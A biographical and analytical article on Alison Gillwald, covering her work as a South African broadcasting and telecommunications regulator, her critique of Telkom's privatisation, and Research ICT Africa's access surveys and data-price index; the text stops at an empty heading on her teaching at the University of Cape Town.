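# Alison Gillwald: from South African telecommunications regulation to Research ICT Africa

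## Broadcasting and telecommunications regulation, 1994 to 1999

Alison Gillwald is a South African researcher on communications and digital policy, and a former telecommunications regulator. She founded Research ICT Africa, a think tank that studies information and communication technology (ICT) policy across Africa, and led it for many years. Before that, in the years just after apartheid, she worked at South Africa's first independent regulators for broadcasting and telephones.

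### Why the transition called for independent regulators

The apartheid state controlled both the airwaves and the telephone network. The South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) carried its propaganda. The state postal service ran the telephone network as a monopoly until 1991, when the government turned the telephone business into a company, Telkom, and kept all the shares. Most people had no phone at home. According to *Experimenting with Institutional Arrangements for Communications Policy and Regulation* (Gillwald, 2001), 89% of white households had a telephone in the mid-1990s, compared with 77% of Asian households, 43% of Coloured households (the South African term for people of mixed descent) and 11% of Black households. The network was also inefficient, with 45 lines in service per employee in 1989, compared with 226 in South Korea.

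With an election approaching, no party at the negotiations of the early 1990s could be sure of a place in the next government, so each had a reason to keep radio and television out of that government's control. This led to a 1993 law creating the Independent Broadcasting Authority (IBA), which started work in 1994. The new Constitution then protected the broadcasting regulator's independence. Gillwald suggested that the law might be the product of "a golden moment in history", when effectively nobody was in power.

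Telephones raised a different problem because the state owned Telkom, the company it would be regulating. Consultants for the outgoing government recommended that Telkom lose all regulatory functions and that the government separate its roles as policymaker and shareholder. But the negotiating parties deadlocked over telecommunications, and many in the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies were reluctant to tackle a subject whose technical and economic side they did not yet understand. They left it for the new government, which never separated the two roles.

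### Journalism, a master's thesis and the 1994 election

Gillwald came to regulation from journalism. Her curriculum vitae, *Alison Gillwald* (2016), lists a journalism degree from Rhodes University in 1979, work on newspapers including *The Rand Daily Mail* and *The Sowetan*, and a lectureship in journalism and politics at Technikon Natal in Durban from 1984. It also lists an honours degree in African politics from the University of Transkei in 1982, but Research ICT Africa says that degree was from Rhodes. She completed a master's degree in politics at the University of Natal in 1994, with a thesis called *Towards a Democratic Media Policy for South Africa*.

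In an article from the same period, Gillwald (1993) argued that the market fails by liberal theory's own standards. In her account, liberal theorists see government as the main threat to a free press and so trust the market to supply people with information. She argued that the more conglomerates, privatisation and deregulation shape the flow of information, the less equal people's access to it becomes and the less independent the media are.

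In 1994 Gillwald joined the advisory board of the Independent Media Commission, which was responsible for ensuring that the media covered the parties equitably in South Africa's first democratic election. Her biographies from Research ICT Africa and iWeek, a South African internet conference, mention the appointment but don't describe her work there.

### The Triple Inquiry

Gillwald then set up the IBA's policy department, in 1994 according to her curriculum vitae or 1995 according to Research ICT Africa. Almost nobody in the country had regulatory experience, and the Department of Home Affairs, which had previously handled broadcasting licences, supplied only one licensing officer and a secretary.

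Her main job was to coordinate the Triple Inquiry, a year of public hearings around the country. The IBA had to work out how to keep public broadcasting viable, how much South African material stations should carry, and how much control newspaper owners should have over radio and television. The original law barred the IBA from issuing broadcasting licences until it had held three inquiries. The South African Government's *Independent Broadcasting Authority Amendment Act 36 of 1995* (1995) removed this restriction, but the minister responsible for broadcasting, Pallo Jordan, still wanted Parliament to settle all three questions before any new private station went ahead.

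The report reached Parliament at the end of August 1995. Jordan (1995) explained its reasoning in *Report on the Future of Public Broadcasting Services*. Without regulation, television funded by advertising drifts towards entertainment, imported programmes and lucrative audiences. Advertisers have little interest in poor viewers, and programmes in African languages are expensive to make. If the SABC alone had to serve those viewers, commercial rivals would take its audience and public broadcasting would become marginal. The IBA therefore proposed similar obligations for public and private channels, which would compete on those terms, as they did in Britain. This is close to Gillwald's 1993 argument, though nothing on record shows that she introduced it into the report.

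The IBA recommended that the SABC go from three television channels to two, plus one by satellite, and that a private competitor start in 1998. The SABC would sell its regional commercial radio stations to help pay for its restructuring. Parliament would fund the SABC's unprofitable work (provincial programming on radio, African-language and local television, and educational broadcasting) through three-year grants. The length of the grants mattered because politicians can more easily pressure a broadcaster that has to ask for money every year.

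The Mail & Guardian's *What else did the IBA report say* (1995) listed the quotas for local content:

- Public television would have to reach 50% within three years, including 20% of drama and 80% of current affairs.
- Private television would have to carry 30%, including 15% of drama and 70% of current affairs.
- Radio stations that played a significant amount of music would start at 20%. By 2000 that would rise to 40% for commercial stations, and to 55% for community stations and the full-spectrum public ones.

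Nobody who controlled a newspaper could control both a radio and a television licence. If the paper had 15% or more of the readers in an area, its owner could not control any station there. The IBA counted a 15% shareholding as control.

Reactions were mostly warm, but a common complaint was that the SABC would be protected from competition for too long. The Mail & Guardian's *A vision of future broadcasting* (1995) called the overall vision solid but asked why the SABC needed more than two years of protection, and Jordan had the same worry. The editorial also pointed out that because the quotas counted airtime, a broadcaster could meet them with the cheapest local programmes it could make and spend most of its budget abroad. The SABC wanted to keep all three channels. According to the Mail & Guardian, it had argued in the hearings that it needed them to serve 11 language communities and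 still show enough entertainment to earn part of its income, although by the end it conceded that it might eventually give one up.

It was unclear who had final authority over licensing. Bierbaum (1995), in *Lobbying expected over TV licences*, quoted IBA councillor William Lane as saying that nobody could change the authority's licensing decision. Saki Macozoma, who chaired the parliamentary committee, disagreed, saying that the IBA exercised its authority within limits that Parliament set.

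The National Assembly adopted the report in early 1996, and some of its proposals survived. In GCIS's *The South African Media Environment*, a government task group on communications described a cross-media rule, similar to the one the IBA had proposed, that now applied to anyone with more than 20% of newspaper circulation in an area. The SABC sold six regional stations, but Parliament let it keep its third television channel, and the government took the proceeds of the sales for the central revenue fund. The SABC also did not receive the three-year grants. GCIS's *Facilitating Change* records that the government failed to comply with Parliament's resolution on them in 1996 and that the SABC had to seek interim funding.

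Gillwald thought this wrecked the plan, because its parts depended on one another. The IBA had costed a smaller SABC and matched the cost to the income from the radio sales. Parliament gave way to the broadcaster, which now had prominent figures from the liberation struggle speaking for it, and the country ended up with "a bloated public broadcaster with fewer means than ever". Gillwald had a stake in the plan because she had coordinated the inquiry, but the task group, which had no such stake, also complained that funding and policy had become disconnected. The rest of the IBA's programme was more successful. Within four years it had licensed 80 community radio stations, six new commercial stations in the big cities and a private television channel, e.tv.

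### The Telecommunications Act and SATRA

Telecommunications reform began with a long public consultation, which led to a widely supported policy paper in 1996. The bill then went through 14 drafts. According to Gillwald, between the twelfth and fourteenth drafts the department took back powers that the policy had promised to the regulator. She believed it did so because the government was about to bring a foreign investor into Telkom and wanted to manage the deal itself.

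South Africa's *Telecommunications Act, 1996* created the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority (SATRA) and required it to be "independent and impartial". To fill SATRA's council, Parliament's communications committees called for public nominations, published a shortlist and interviewed the candidates in open hearings. They could recommend at most 50% more candidates than there were seats, and the president chose from those. The council had a chairperson and three to five other members, all full-time. The act disqualified party officials, public servants and anyone with a substantial financial interest in the industry.

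President Nelson Mandela appointed Gillwald to the founding council in 1997, and she says she served with five others. The council's decision-making powers were limited. The division of powers below comes mostly from the Act, while the description of the minister's control over regulations comes from Gillwald.

| Matter | SATRA's part | The minister's part |
|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | Planned it and licensed its use | Issued Telkom's own radio licence |
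| Value-added services, such as email | Granted licences | Issued Telkom's own licence |
| Fixed-line, mobile, long-distance and international services | Held hearings and made a recommendation | Invited applications and took the decision |
| Telkom's main licence | Gave its views, then monitored compliance | Set the conditions and issued the licence |
| Regulations | Drafted them | Approved them before they took effect |
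| SATRA's budget | Submitted estimates | Approved them, in consultation with the finance minister |

The minister could also issue policy directions, which SATRA had to follow. To issue one, the minister had to consult SATRA, publish a draft, give the public 30 days to comment and refer the text to Parliament's committees, but SATRA could not veto the direction.

In May 1997 the minister, by then Jay Naidoo, issued Telkom's licences. Telkom got the exclusive right to provide local, long-distance and international calls for five years, with a sixth if it met all its targets for new lines. In return it had to double the network to nearly six million lines. This was South Africa's version of managed liberalisation, meaning competition introduced in stages under state control. The monopoly would pay for connecting the people apartheid had left out, and rivals would come later. SBC, an American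 company, and Telekom Malaysia bought 30% of Telkom the same year. The government kept its agreement with them confidential, even from SATRA.

### The 1997 internet dispute

Telkom's exclusive rights covered phone calls, payphones and the lines that all other networks used. The licence left unclear whether these rights covered internet access, and this became one of the new council's first major disputes.

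Private companies had built the internet business in South Africa before Telkom took much interest. According to Brooks and Edwards in *The South African Internet*, when Telkom entered the market in June 1996, the private providers formed the Internet Service Providers Association (ISPA) and complained to the Competition Board. They accused Telkom, among other things, of subsidising its internet arm from its monopoly and pricing below cost. The board could make little progress while nobody knew whether the monopoly extended to the internet.

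SATRA opened hearings on 11 June 1997. The Mail & Guardian's *Telkom monopoly hearings begin* (1997) summarised Telkom's argument that internet access was a basic network service like the telephone. Telkom said private firms that rented its lines and sold plain access were reselling bandwidth without adding anything, which the Act forbade. In its view, they could offer email, web hosting and databases, but should leave the connection to Telkom. ISPA answered that private initiative had created the industry and that Telkom was trying to take it over.

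In September 1997 the regulator, SATRA, published its *Discussion Paper on the Internet Protocol*, which reduced the dispute to the legal question of whether internet access was a basic service or a "value-added network service". Only Telkom could sell basic services, while anyone with the right licence could sell value-added ones, although they would still have to use Telkom's lines.

The providers had the stronger case on the wording. The Act counted "protocol conversion" and "access to a database" as value-added services. A dial-up connection has to convert between voice-line and data-network protocols, and it gives the customer access to databases all over the world. A more technical argument rested on the layers into which engineers divide a network. The lowest two carry signals across the line, and the internet protocol is in the third. Telkom took responsibility for only the first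 two layers on its existing data lines, which suggested that its monopoly also stopped there. Its own licence for value-added services listed "Internet service provision" as an example, though Telkom could reply that this meant information services and not the bare connection.

Telkom's better arguments were practical. Dial-up sessions lasted much longer than phone calls and tied up the local exchange, and someone had to pay for the upgrades. Telkom could cross-subsidise access in rural areas. People would also start making phone calls over the internet, which would breach Telkom's voice monopoly, and nobody could realistically stop them. In its paper, SATRA took these points seriously but noted that the efficiency argument was somewhat weaker because government policy was to reduce exclusivity over time. The cross-subsidy for building rural lines would continue either way, since every provider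 had to use Telkom's network.

SATRA ruled for the providers in mid-October. According to Karras (1997), in *Pushing back the Internet's frontiers*, it decided that internet access was a value-added service, that the providers would set up a shared exchange point to keep local traffic in the country, and that they would have to contribute to universal service. Telkom went to court in early December. It said losing would cost it R1 billion in future earnings, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Telkom tries to haul in the Net* (1997), and the providers scoffed that Telkom already earned R400 million from them.

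The High Court gave judgment in *Telkom v Maepa* (Nape Maepa chaired SATRA) on 8 April 1998. *Telecommunications monopoly in South Africa* (1999), a law journal article, records that by then all the parties agreed that SATRA's pronouncement did not have the force of law. SATRA's internet ruling was therefore less of a victory than it had looked in October, and according to the article, a court might still have to resolve the technical issues. The article also describes SATRA as inconsistent. Two months before the internet ruling, the regulator had ruled against "call-back" operators, who let customers make international calls at cheaper foreign rates, partly to protect Telkom's revenue and without giving the operators a chance to put their case.

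No available record shows how Gillwald voted or what she argued in either matter. She was not among the eleven people, including ISPA's joint chair David Frankel, whom SATRA named to the committee that advised it on the internet question. Her curriculum vitae records that she spoke in Namibia in 1997 about setting up an independent telecommunications regulator. It also records that in 1998 she chaired a working group at the meeting that established a task force on gender at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

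### Her departure and the merger into ICASA

Gillwald left SATRA before it closed, but no reliable source gives the date or the reason. The University of Cape Town's *Prof Alison Gillwald* says only that she founded a training centre at the University of the Witwatersrand in 1999 "after serving a term". The Act required about half of the first ordinary councillors, chosen by lot, to step down after two years. She may have been one of them, since a two-year term from 1997 would have ended in 1999, but this is a guess from the dates. She had probably left by the time she took the university job, because councillors could not hold other paid employment.

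The government was already planning to merge the two regulators. The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Attacks on the Press in 1997* (1998) noted fears that the IBA would lose its independence in the merger, because the minister could intervene directly in SATRA's affairs. The government argued, reasonably enough, that broadcasting and telecommunications were converging on the same technology and that a country short of specialists could not easily staff two authorities.

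Gillwald also described failings at both regulators. The IBA had embarrassed the government through credit card misuse and poor accounting, and budget cuts had then left it unable to do its licensing work. SATRA ran into difficulty over a third mobile phone licence. It recommended two new licences, the minister invited applications for one, and councillors took sides. When SATRA eventually chose the Cell C consortium, a losing bidder went to court alleging political interference, and the parties settled minutes before the judge was due to rule. Gillwald later blamed a shortage of money and skills for much of the regulators' weakness.

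SATRA was still quarrelling with the government in its last months. The Mail & Guardian's *Satra Ignores Minister* (2000) reported that in June 2000 SATRA's council reinstated rules on connecting rival networks that Naidoo's successor, Ivy Matsepe-Casaburri, had tried to withdraw. Later that year the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA) replaced both SATRA and the broadcasting regulator. The law that created ICASA mainly merged the two councils, and left the existing broadcasting and telecommunications Acts in force until the government could write new ones.

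## Teaching, public boards and research on failed reform, 1999 to 2009

### The LINK Centre

Both regulators had struggled to find people who knew how to regulate. In 1999 Gillwald founded the Learning Information Networking and Knowledge (LINK) Centre in the Graduate School of Public and Development Management at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) to train people in regulation. Two years later she wrote that a lack of skilled staff had left all three of the country's communications regulators "out-regulated by the industry". The state spent little on training and hired outside consultants to fill the gaps. She later argued that relying on consultants made the shortage worse, because they didn't pass on their skills and the regulator never built up its own.

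LINK began with a professional certificate for executives and by the end of the decade offered a master's degree in ICT policy and regulation. Its students were policymakers, regulators and people from the network operators, and iWeek reported that LINK had trained hundreds of them by about 2009. The centre also did research and consultancy. Gillwald's curriculum vitae lists work for ICASA on local content and on licences for areas with few telephones, a ten-year review of telecommunications regulation for the Presidency, and advice to the Competition Commission on a complaint against Telkom. Research ICT Africa started at LINK as a research network.

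In 2000 Gillwald founded the *Southern African Journal of Information and Communication*, which covered broadcasting and telecommunications policy. The Department of Education accredited it as an academic journal. She edited it and published two of her main papers on South African reform there. She left Wits in 2008.

### Selling Telkom first

Over the same years, Gillwald developed an explanation for why telecommunications reform had gone wrong. Most of the figures are in *Stimulating Investment in Network Extension* (Gillwald, 2003), which she updated into early 2004.

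Her account starts in 1997, when SBC and Telekom Malaysia bought 30% of Telkom for R5.6 billion (US$1.22 billion), then the largest telecommunications investment ever made in Africa. The government had offered five years without competition to attract a serious bidder and a good price, which tied the Treasury's interest to Telkom's monopoly. Near the end of the five years, the government was preparing to list Telkom on the stock market, and competition would have lowered the share price. The government sold another 25% in March 2003, at R28 a share. A year later the shares were above R70, and the government called the listing a triumph.

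Gillwald (2005), in *Good intentions, poor outcomes*, argued that this was a common result of the reform model that international agencies recommended. The model combined privatisation, competition and an independent regulator, but governments privatised and neglected the other two. She traced the problem to the market structure that privatisation left behind. Telkom was "vertically integrated", meaning that it owned the lines its rivals had to rent and also competed with them for customers. A company in that position gains by charging its rivals too much or connecting them late.

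A regulator can try to stop this, but it has to watch the company constantly and know what its services cost. Telkom would always know more about its costs than the regulator did, and the law gave Telkom the whole monopoly period to draw up the accounts that the regulator needed. Internet and data companies spent 70% to 80% of their budgets on facilities they had to get from Telkom, and their part of the market shrank during the monopoly.

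The minister was both Telkom's main shareholder and the policymaker for its competitors, which made this harder to fix. Rules on connecting networks, leasing lines and reviewing Telkom's prices waited months or even years for the ministry's approval. The delay gave companies time to lobby the minister against decisions the regulator had already reached through public hearings.

Managed liberalisation was supposed to produce a fixed-line competitor when the monopoly ended in May 2002. The government reserved 30% of the new company for the communications arms of the state electricity and transport companies, and 19% for a black economic empowerment group. That left 51% for outside investors. The regulator held two rounds of bidding and rejected every bidder for failing to meet the ministry's minimum requirements. The minister then gave two of the rejected bidders 26% between them, and the government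 kept the last 25% until it could find a buyer. The company, Neotel, opened in mid-2006 with a limited service for businesses.

For households, the main effect was on prices. Gillwald took her figures from the economist William Melody, whose critique of Telkom's price increases LINK had published. Between 1997 and 2002, Telkom raised its residential connection charge by 56% and its monthly subscription by 53%. A three-minute local call at peak times went from R0.31 to R1.11. Telkom modernised the network and spent nearly R50 billion on the 2.8 million new lines its licence required. But about two million lines were no longer in use by the end of the monopoly, and only about 30% of households still had a Telkom line.

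In the 2005 article, Gillwald argued that simply letting everyone into the market would put an even heavier burden on regulators who were already struggling. She wanted to separate Telkom's network from its retail business, so that the network business would make money whoever used it and have less reason to obstruct anyone. Her emphasis later shifted somewhat. Research ICT Africa's *Good intentions, poor outcomes* (2009), a talk that reused the article's title, called for the government to end protectionism and open the market, alongside a plan for investing in a regional backbone network.

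### Broadband and a second state company

In *Between Two Stools* (2007), Gillwald applied the argument to broadband. In 2006 Morocco had 325,000 fixed broadband connections and South Africa had fewer than 200,000. Telkom had introduced ADSL, which provides broadband over ordinary telephone lines, only in 2003. Many in the industry believed it had delayed to protect an older digital service that it had not yet paid off. In both broadband and mobile phones, the prospect of competition did more for customers than the regulator had. Telkom launched ADSL after companies bidding for the second licence described the broadband they would offer. The two existing mobile operators had similarly rushed to sign up prepaid customers, whom they had thought too poor to be profitable, once they expected a third operator to pursue them.

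In 2006 the government announced a state-owned broadband company, Infraco, without consulting the public. Infraco would take over the long-distance fibre networks of the state electricity and transport companies and sell capacity at close to cost. Alec Erwin, the minister of public enterprises, told Gillwald in an interview that the sector had been badly regulated and that the government had failed to separate regulation from ownership. But he thought private investors would never build a backbone in poor areas, so the state had to own it and let others compete to sell services over it.

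This was closer to Gillwald's own proposal than the dispute suggests. Both wanted a backbone that did not favour one retailer, and Erwin agreed in principle that splitting up Telkom might have been cheaper, though he said reopening that debate "would have tied us up in knots for ever". Gillwald accepted that Infraco might bring prices down, but she objected that the state was repeating the arrangement that had failed with Telkom. Neotel's managing director said his company would have exclusive use of Infraco's network for two to three years. The government had also invested in its own undersea cable, and was refusing to let a private cable, Seacom, land in South Africa unless South Africans owned most of it. By then the state held 38% of Telkom, 30% of Neotel, 74% of Infraco and all of Sentech, a broadcasting signal company that also had a telecommunications licence.

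She proposed a strong regulator and a separation between the people who ran state companies and the people who made policy. She suggested moving either the shareholdings or the policymaking to another department, much as consultants had recommended before 1994. Infraco is an awkward case for this separation, because it belonged to the Department of Public Enterprises while the Department of Communications made the policy, and by her own account the Department of Communications still protected the state's investments. Separating the roles doesn't help much if both departments answer to a cabinet that wants the state company to succeed.

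### The doctorate

Gillwald received her doctorate from Wits in 2009, under the supervision of Robin Mansell of the London School of Economics. Her thesis, *Wire Less*, asks why a fairly well-resourced democracy that understood the importance of affordable communications failed to provide them. She interviewed key decision-makers at length, analysed documents and built a case study of the first decade of reform. She divided the decade into three overlapping periods:

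- The privatisation of Telkom.
- The further opening of the mobile market and the end of Telkom's fixed-line monopoly.
- "Convergence", when the government rewrote the law to deal with broadcasting, telephones and the internet together.

The thesis examines the sector as an "institutional constellation", in which the arrangement of institutions helps determine what policy achieves. This framework helps identify structural causes, such as the conflict between the state's roles. It cannot easily explain why policy changed when it did, so Gillwald also traced the people who brought particular ideas into government or resisted them.

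Gillwald concluded that the new government had incompatible aims. It adopted the global reform model to gain credibility abroad, but believed it could transform the sector only through state control. It ended up between the two approaches and could not deliver on either. Most earlier research had explained the sector's poor performance in economic terms. Hers was a political explanation, which implies that better economic advice would not have been enough.

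### How well the explanation holds up

Robert Horwitz and Willie Currie reached a similar verdict in their 2007 paper, *Another instance where privatization trumped liberalization*. They found that the reform had largely failed, that Telkom had used its monopoly to block competition, and that the government had "largely sabotaged" the regulator. Their agreement with Gillwald carries less weight because she had interviewed Currie for her broadband paper and relied on Horwitz's history of the reforms.

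However, their interview with Jim Myers, who had run SBC's South African operations, gave them evidence that her papers lack. The Mail & Guardian summarised the interview in *Study in botched reform* (2007). Myers said that once SBC realised it was the only bidder left for Telkom, it moved its corporate legal team from San Antonio to South Africa to help draft the Telecommunications Act. He also said that the shareholders' agreement stayed secret because it gave the investors so much control that publishing it would have caused an outcry. Under one clause, Telkom and the investors would not have to follow any later legislation that violated the agreement. If Myers was right, the government not only neglected regulation in its hurry to sell but also promised the buyers protection from it.

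Horwitz and Currie were also blunter about motives. They blamed the ANC leadership's reluctance to trust democratic bodies it did not directly control, and described well-connected party members getting rich in the name of black economic empowerment. In her papers, Gillwald focuses more on how the institutions were set up. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies, because a better-designed regulator is not much use against a government determined to get around it.

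The two million lost fixed lines are the weakest part of Gillwald's case. She attributed the losses largely to high prices, and Horwitz and Currie agreed, adding that Telkom's billing methods did not suit rural areas. But prepaid mobile phones were spreading at the same time, and some households presumably gave up a fixed line because they preferred mobile. In her own comparison with other Southern African and middle-income countries, only Zambia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Morocco had slower fixed-line growth than South Africa, and Morocco was included because people often cited it as a model of successful reform. A shrinking fixed network is therefore poor evidence that reform has failed. The price increases and the shrinking market for Telkom's data competitors are much better evidence.

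The growth of mobile phones also complicates the claim that reform failed to widen access. By 2001 there were more than three times as many mobile subscribers as fixed lines, and mobile accounted for 95% of the growth in telephone connections between 1997 and 2002. Gillwald argued that mobile had flourished largely because the government and the regulator were focused on other things.

Charley Lewis's research on the policies meant to bring telephones to everyone partly supports Gillwald. These policies included a fund that operators paid into and special licences for under-served areas. In *Universal Access and Service Interventions in South Africa*, he found that they had little to do with the growth of mobile access. He judged them more favourably in *Universal Access and Service in South Africa* (2017), where he used a framework for assessing policy success and failure and argued that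 the record was more mixed than critics allowed. Gillwald was asking whether people got cheap and reliable service, so the two disagree less than they appear to.

It is also hard to know what would have happened under the full reform model. Gillwald argued that South Africa never properly applied it, and conceded that very few developing countries had. Most of the evidence that it works came from rich countries. She thought a more open market would have left South Africa better off overall, but admitted that the benefit was hard to quantify and that nobody had worked out what Telkom would have sold for without its monopoly.

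Gillwald was also analysing a system she had helped to run. This gave her an unusually close view of how the ministry and the regulator dealt with each other, but also a reason to look for causes outside the regulator, such as the shortages of money and skills that she blamed for much of its weakness. Her consultancy raises a similar issue. She advised the Competition Commission on a case that data companies brought against Telkom, and later cited the ruling as significant. The commission found against Telkom in 2004 and recommended a fine of R3.7 billion.

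### Public posts and later regrets

While she was writing these criticisms, Gillwald kept accepting public appointments. In 2000 she joined an advisory group to Africa's communication ministers, headed by South Africa's minister, Ivy Matsepe-Casaburri. Matsepe-Casaburri later appointed her to chair the Digital Broadcasting Advisory Body, in 2002 according to iWeek.

She then joined the board of the SABC. She had helped to plan the broadcaster's restructuring ten years earlier and had since complained about its size. The president appointed her after public nominations and a process in Parliament. According to iWeek, she was appointed in 2005 and reappointed in 2008. Other biographies give different starting years for both the advisory body and the SABC board.

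In a magazine interview with the journalist Lesley Stones, Gillwald said that things had not turned out as she would have wished at either SATRA or the SABC. "The outcomes are collective", she said, and "you only have so much influence" (Stones, 2012, *Woman on top*). She blamed a system that let politicians veto regulatory decisions and made appointments based on party loyalty. She also said that many good things had come from her work there, and that Matsepe-Casaburri had held back the market as minister.

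SATRA was subject to a political veto, but the published interview gives no example from the SABC, so it is harder to tell how far the same explanation applies there. Gillwald was also fairly kind to her own generation of appointees, saying that the early ones had party credentials but were competent and had enough standing to stop the ministry from encroaching on their powers. Her 2003 paper describes a ministry that held most of the important powers from the start and held up the regulator's rules for years, which suggests that the appointees' standing did little to limit it.

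Stones asked whether she would go back. Gillwald, who said she had not been a card-carrying ANC member for years, replied that it seemed counter-productive to return to something "demonstrably dysfunctional" when she could get more done outside.

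## Building and leading Research ICT Africa, 2003 to 2025

### From a university network to a think tank

In *Africa E-Access & Usage Index*, a 2005 presentation, Gillwald said that the LINK Centre's research network, Research ICT Africa (RIA), was a response to policymakers' and regulators' growing need for information about their own countries. One institution in each country joined the network to build a shared body of data. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for the work. The Communication Initiative's *Connecting ICTs to Development* lists RIA among the networks whose formation IDRC commissioned.

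Research ICT Africa (RIA) probably began in 2002 or 2003. In about 2009, iWeek said RIA was in its seventh year, and in 2012 Gillwald spoke of a decade of work. RIA's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025) says Gillwald built the organisation over "more than two decades", which fits these dates. But RIA's biography of her describes the organisation as 30 years old, which would put its founding in about 1995, when she was coordinating the Triple Inquiry and the LINK Centre did not yet exist.

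By October 2008 the EDGE Institute in Johannesburg was hosting RIA, which then covered 20 countries. By 2010 RIA was publishing from Cape Town, where it became an independent think tank with its own board.

### Counting people instead of SIM cards

Phone companies know how many SIM cards are active on their networks, but not how many people own them. Suppose a country has 100 adults, and 40 of them have no phone. Of the other 60, 30 have one SIM card, 20 have two and 10 have three, perhaps to get the cheapest rate on each network. The companies will count 30 + 40 + 30 = 100 SIM cards, which looks like one for every adult. A demand-side survey, in which researchers ask people directly, will show that only 60% have a phone. It can also show whether the other 40 are mostly women, or poor, or living in rural areas.

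Coverage figures can mislead in a similar way. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported figures from the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, showing that only 9% of Africans live outside mobile broadband coverage, while another 63% are covered but don't use mobile internet.

Survey results also depend on the questions. *South Africa Connect* (2013), the Department of Communications' national broadband policy, gave three figures for internet access. RIA found that 33.7% of individuals had access. The census found that 32.9% of households had at least one member who went online somewhere, including at work or in an internet café. RIA also found that only 19.7% of households had their own connection. All three figures could be right, but a government that wanted to connect homes would need the last one.

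RIA combined its surveys with industry data and a separate survey of how people in the sector rated their regulators. In *Towards Evidence Based ICT Policy*, Gillwald (2008) said the aim was an index that would show decision-makers how well their policies were performing.

### What the surveys found

The first household survey, in 2004 and 2005, covered ten countries, including South Africa, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Zambia. The data suggested that people at all income levels were using mobile phones instead of fixed lines. This suggests that high prices were not the only reason South African households gave up their Telkom lines.

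RIA surveyed 17 countries in 2007 and 2008. *Gender Assessment of ICT Access and Usage in Africa* (2010), which used the results, found that phones and computers were concentrated in towns and almost absent from some rural areas. Income limited who could use them. As the technology became more complex, literacy and education mattered more, which put many women at a further disadvantage.

The latest completed round of the survey, now called After Access, took place in 2022 and 2023 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. RIA presented the results at the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG). According to AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), interviewers in each country visited at least 1,000 households, questioning one randomly chosen person over 15 in each, and surveyed at least 499 businesses with up to ten employees.

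Overall, 38% of people had internet access. The table shows how far men were ahead of women, and urban residents ahead of rural ones, in the six countries with figures in the presentation. A gap of 100% means the first group was twice as likely to have access.

| Country | Gender gap, 2012 | Gender gap, 2022 | Urban-rural gap, 2012 | Urban-rural gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 36% | 2% | 57% | 23% |
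| Kenya | 60% | 23% | -1% | 58% |
| Ghana | 91% | 27% | 78% | 42% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Ethiopia | 106% | 52% | 289% | 167% |
| Uganda | 116% | 57% | 125% | 110% |

RIA said that both kinds of gap had been declining, but in Nigeria both were wider than in 2012. The exact figures are uncertain because a national percentage based on about 1,000 respondents is accurate to within about three points at best, and percentages for women or rural residents alone are less accurate. Small errors also have a large effect on the gap where few people are online. If 15% of men and 10% of women have access, the gap is 50%, but if the true figure for women is 12%, the gap is 25%.

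In every country, the price of data was the main limit on use among people already online. Cheaper data alone would not get many of the others online, because in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda their main barrier was having no suitable device, and in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa it was not knowing how to use the internet.

Being online also didn't guarantee much economic benefit. About 97% of internet users were on social networks, but only 29% of the men and 22% of the women used government services online. In South Africa, 65% of the small businesses had a smartphone for work, but only 38% used the internet for business.

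Research ICT Africa's country reports also found inequalities by education and income. In Tanzania, *Digital Africa post the pandemic* found that 74% of people owned a mobile phone, but only 19% had a smartphone and 23% were online, with clear divides by gender, education and income. In South Africa, 70% were online, but *Digital Africa post the Pandemic* (2024) warned that this average did not show the large differences between groups.

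RIA also used interviews and focus groups to look for explanations that a questionnaire might miss. ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap* describes a study based on more than 1,000 interviews and focus groups with teenage girls, teachers, health workers and members of women's collectives in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda.

### Comparing prices

Research ICT Africa (RIA) has collected mobile prices since 2010. Its *Mobile data prices* (2019) explains that the RIA price index uses a method from the International Telecommunication Union. Researchers record every operator's advertised prepaid prices in about 50 countries and work out the cheapest way to buy a fixed amount of data. If a plan lasts less than a month, they count its price as many times as needed to cover four weeks, so a one-week plan costing $1 counts as $4.

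In 2012 Gillwald told Stones that South Africa had ranked about 30th in a comparison of prepaid mobile prices in 47 countries. It did better on contracts. NewsDay's *SA cheapest for mobile data in Africa* (2013) reported that a gigabyte on contract cost $9.81, less than in Ghana, Kenya or Tanzania, because operators were competing for South Africa's many contract customers. Cheaper contract data was little help to people with irregular incomes, who mostly needed prepaid.

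Research ICT Africa's *RAMP index insights* (2026) compared the price of the cheapest monthly gigabyte in 44 countries in the last quarter of 2025. It cost $0.51 in Mauritania and $16.72 in Seychelles. South Africa is somewhere in the middle. In the third quarter of 2024, it was among neither the ten cheapest countries nor the ten most expensive, so its price was between $1.47 and $5.03. This doesn't show that South Africa has improved since 2012, because the 2012 comparison covered prepaid mobile prices more generally.

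Low prices don't necessarily get people online. Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda were among the ten cheapest countries in 2024, but more than half of their adults were offline in 2022. A dollar is also worth more to a poorer household, so RIA adjusts the prices for purchasing power once a year.

It is hard to tell from the index why prices are low in some countries. RIA attributed low prices in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ghana to competition, shared infrastructure and state support, but it also said that low incomes had forced operators there to charge less. If incomes are the main reason, the low prices are weaker evidence for the reforms that Gillwald and RIA have long recommended.

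### Dependence on donors

The surveys were expensive, and in 2012 Gillwald was losing sleep over funding. IDRC had supported RIA for years, but the recession was threatening that support, and she told Stones that a decade of work might stop.

The surveys continued but covered fewer countries, down from 17 in 2007 and 2008 to 12 in 2012. Gillwald led the South African study in 2012, according to *Understanding Internet Going Mobile*. IDRC and Sweden's development agency, Sida, had supported the earlier surveys, and Research ICT Africa's *After Access 2022 survey* records that the Gates Foundation paid for the 2022 round. Gillwald (2022), in *new After Access report from RIA*, told a mailing list that the Gates grant would cover eight countries. She hoped to reach 15 with money from Sida, IDRC and possibly the World Bank, but RIA surveyed seven.

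The 2026 round covers only Kenya and Rwanda. According to Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026), Rwanda had not been surveyed since 2018. Such long gaps make it hard to link a change in access to any particular policy.

### Teaching at the University of Cape Town

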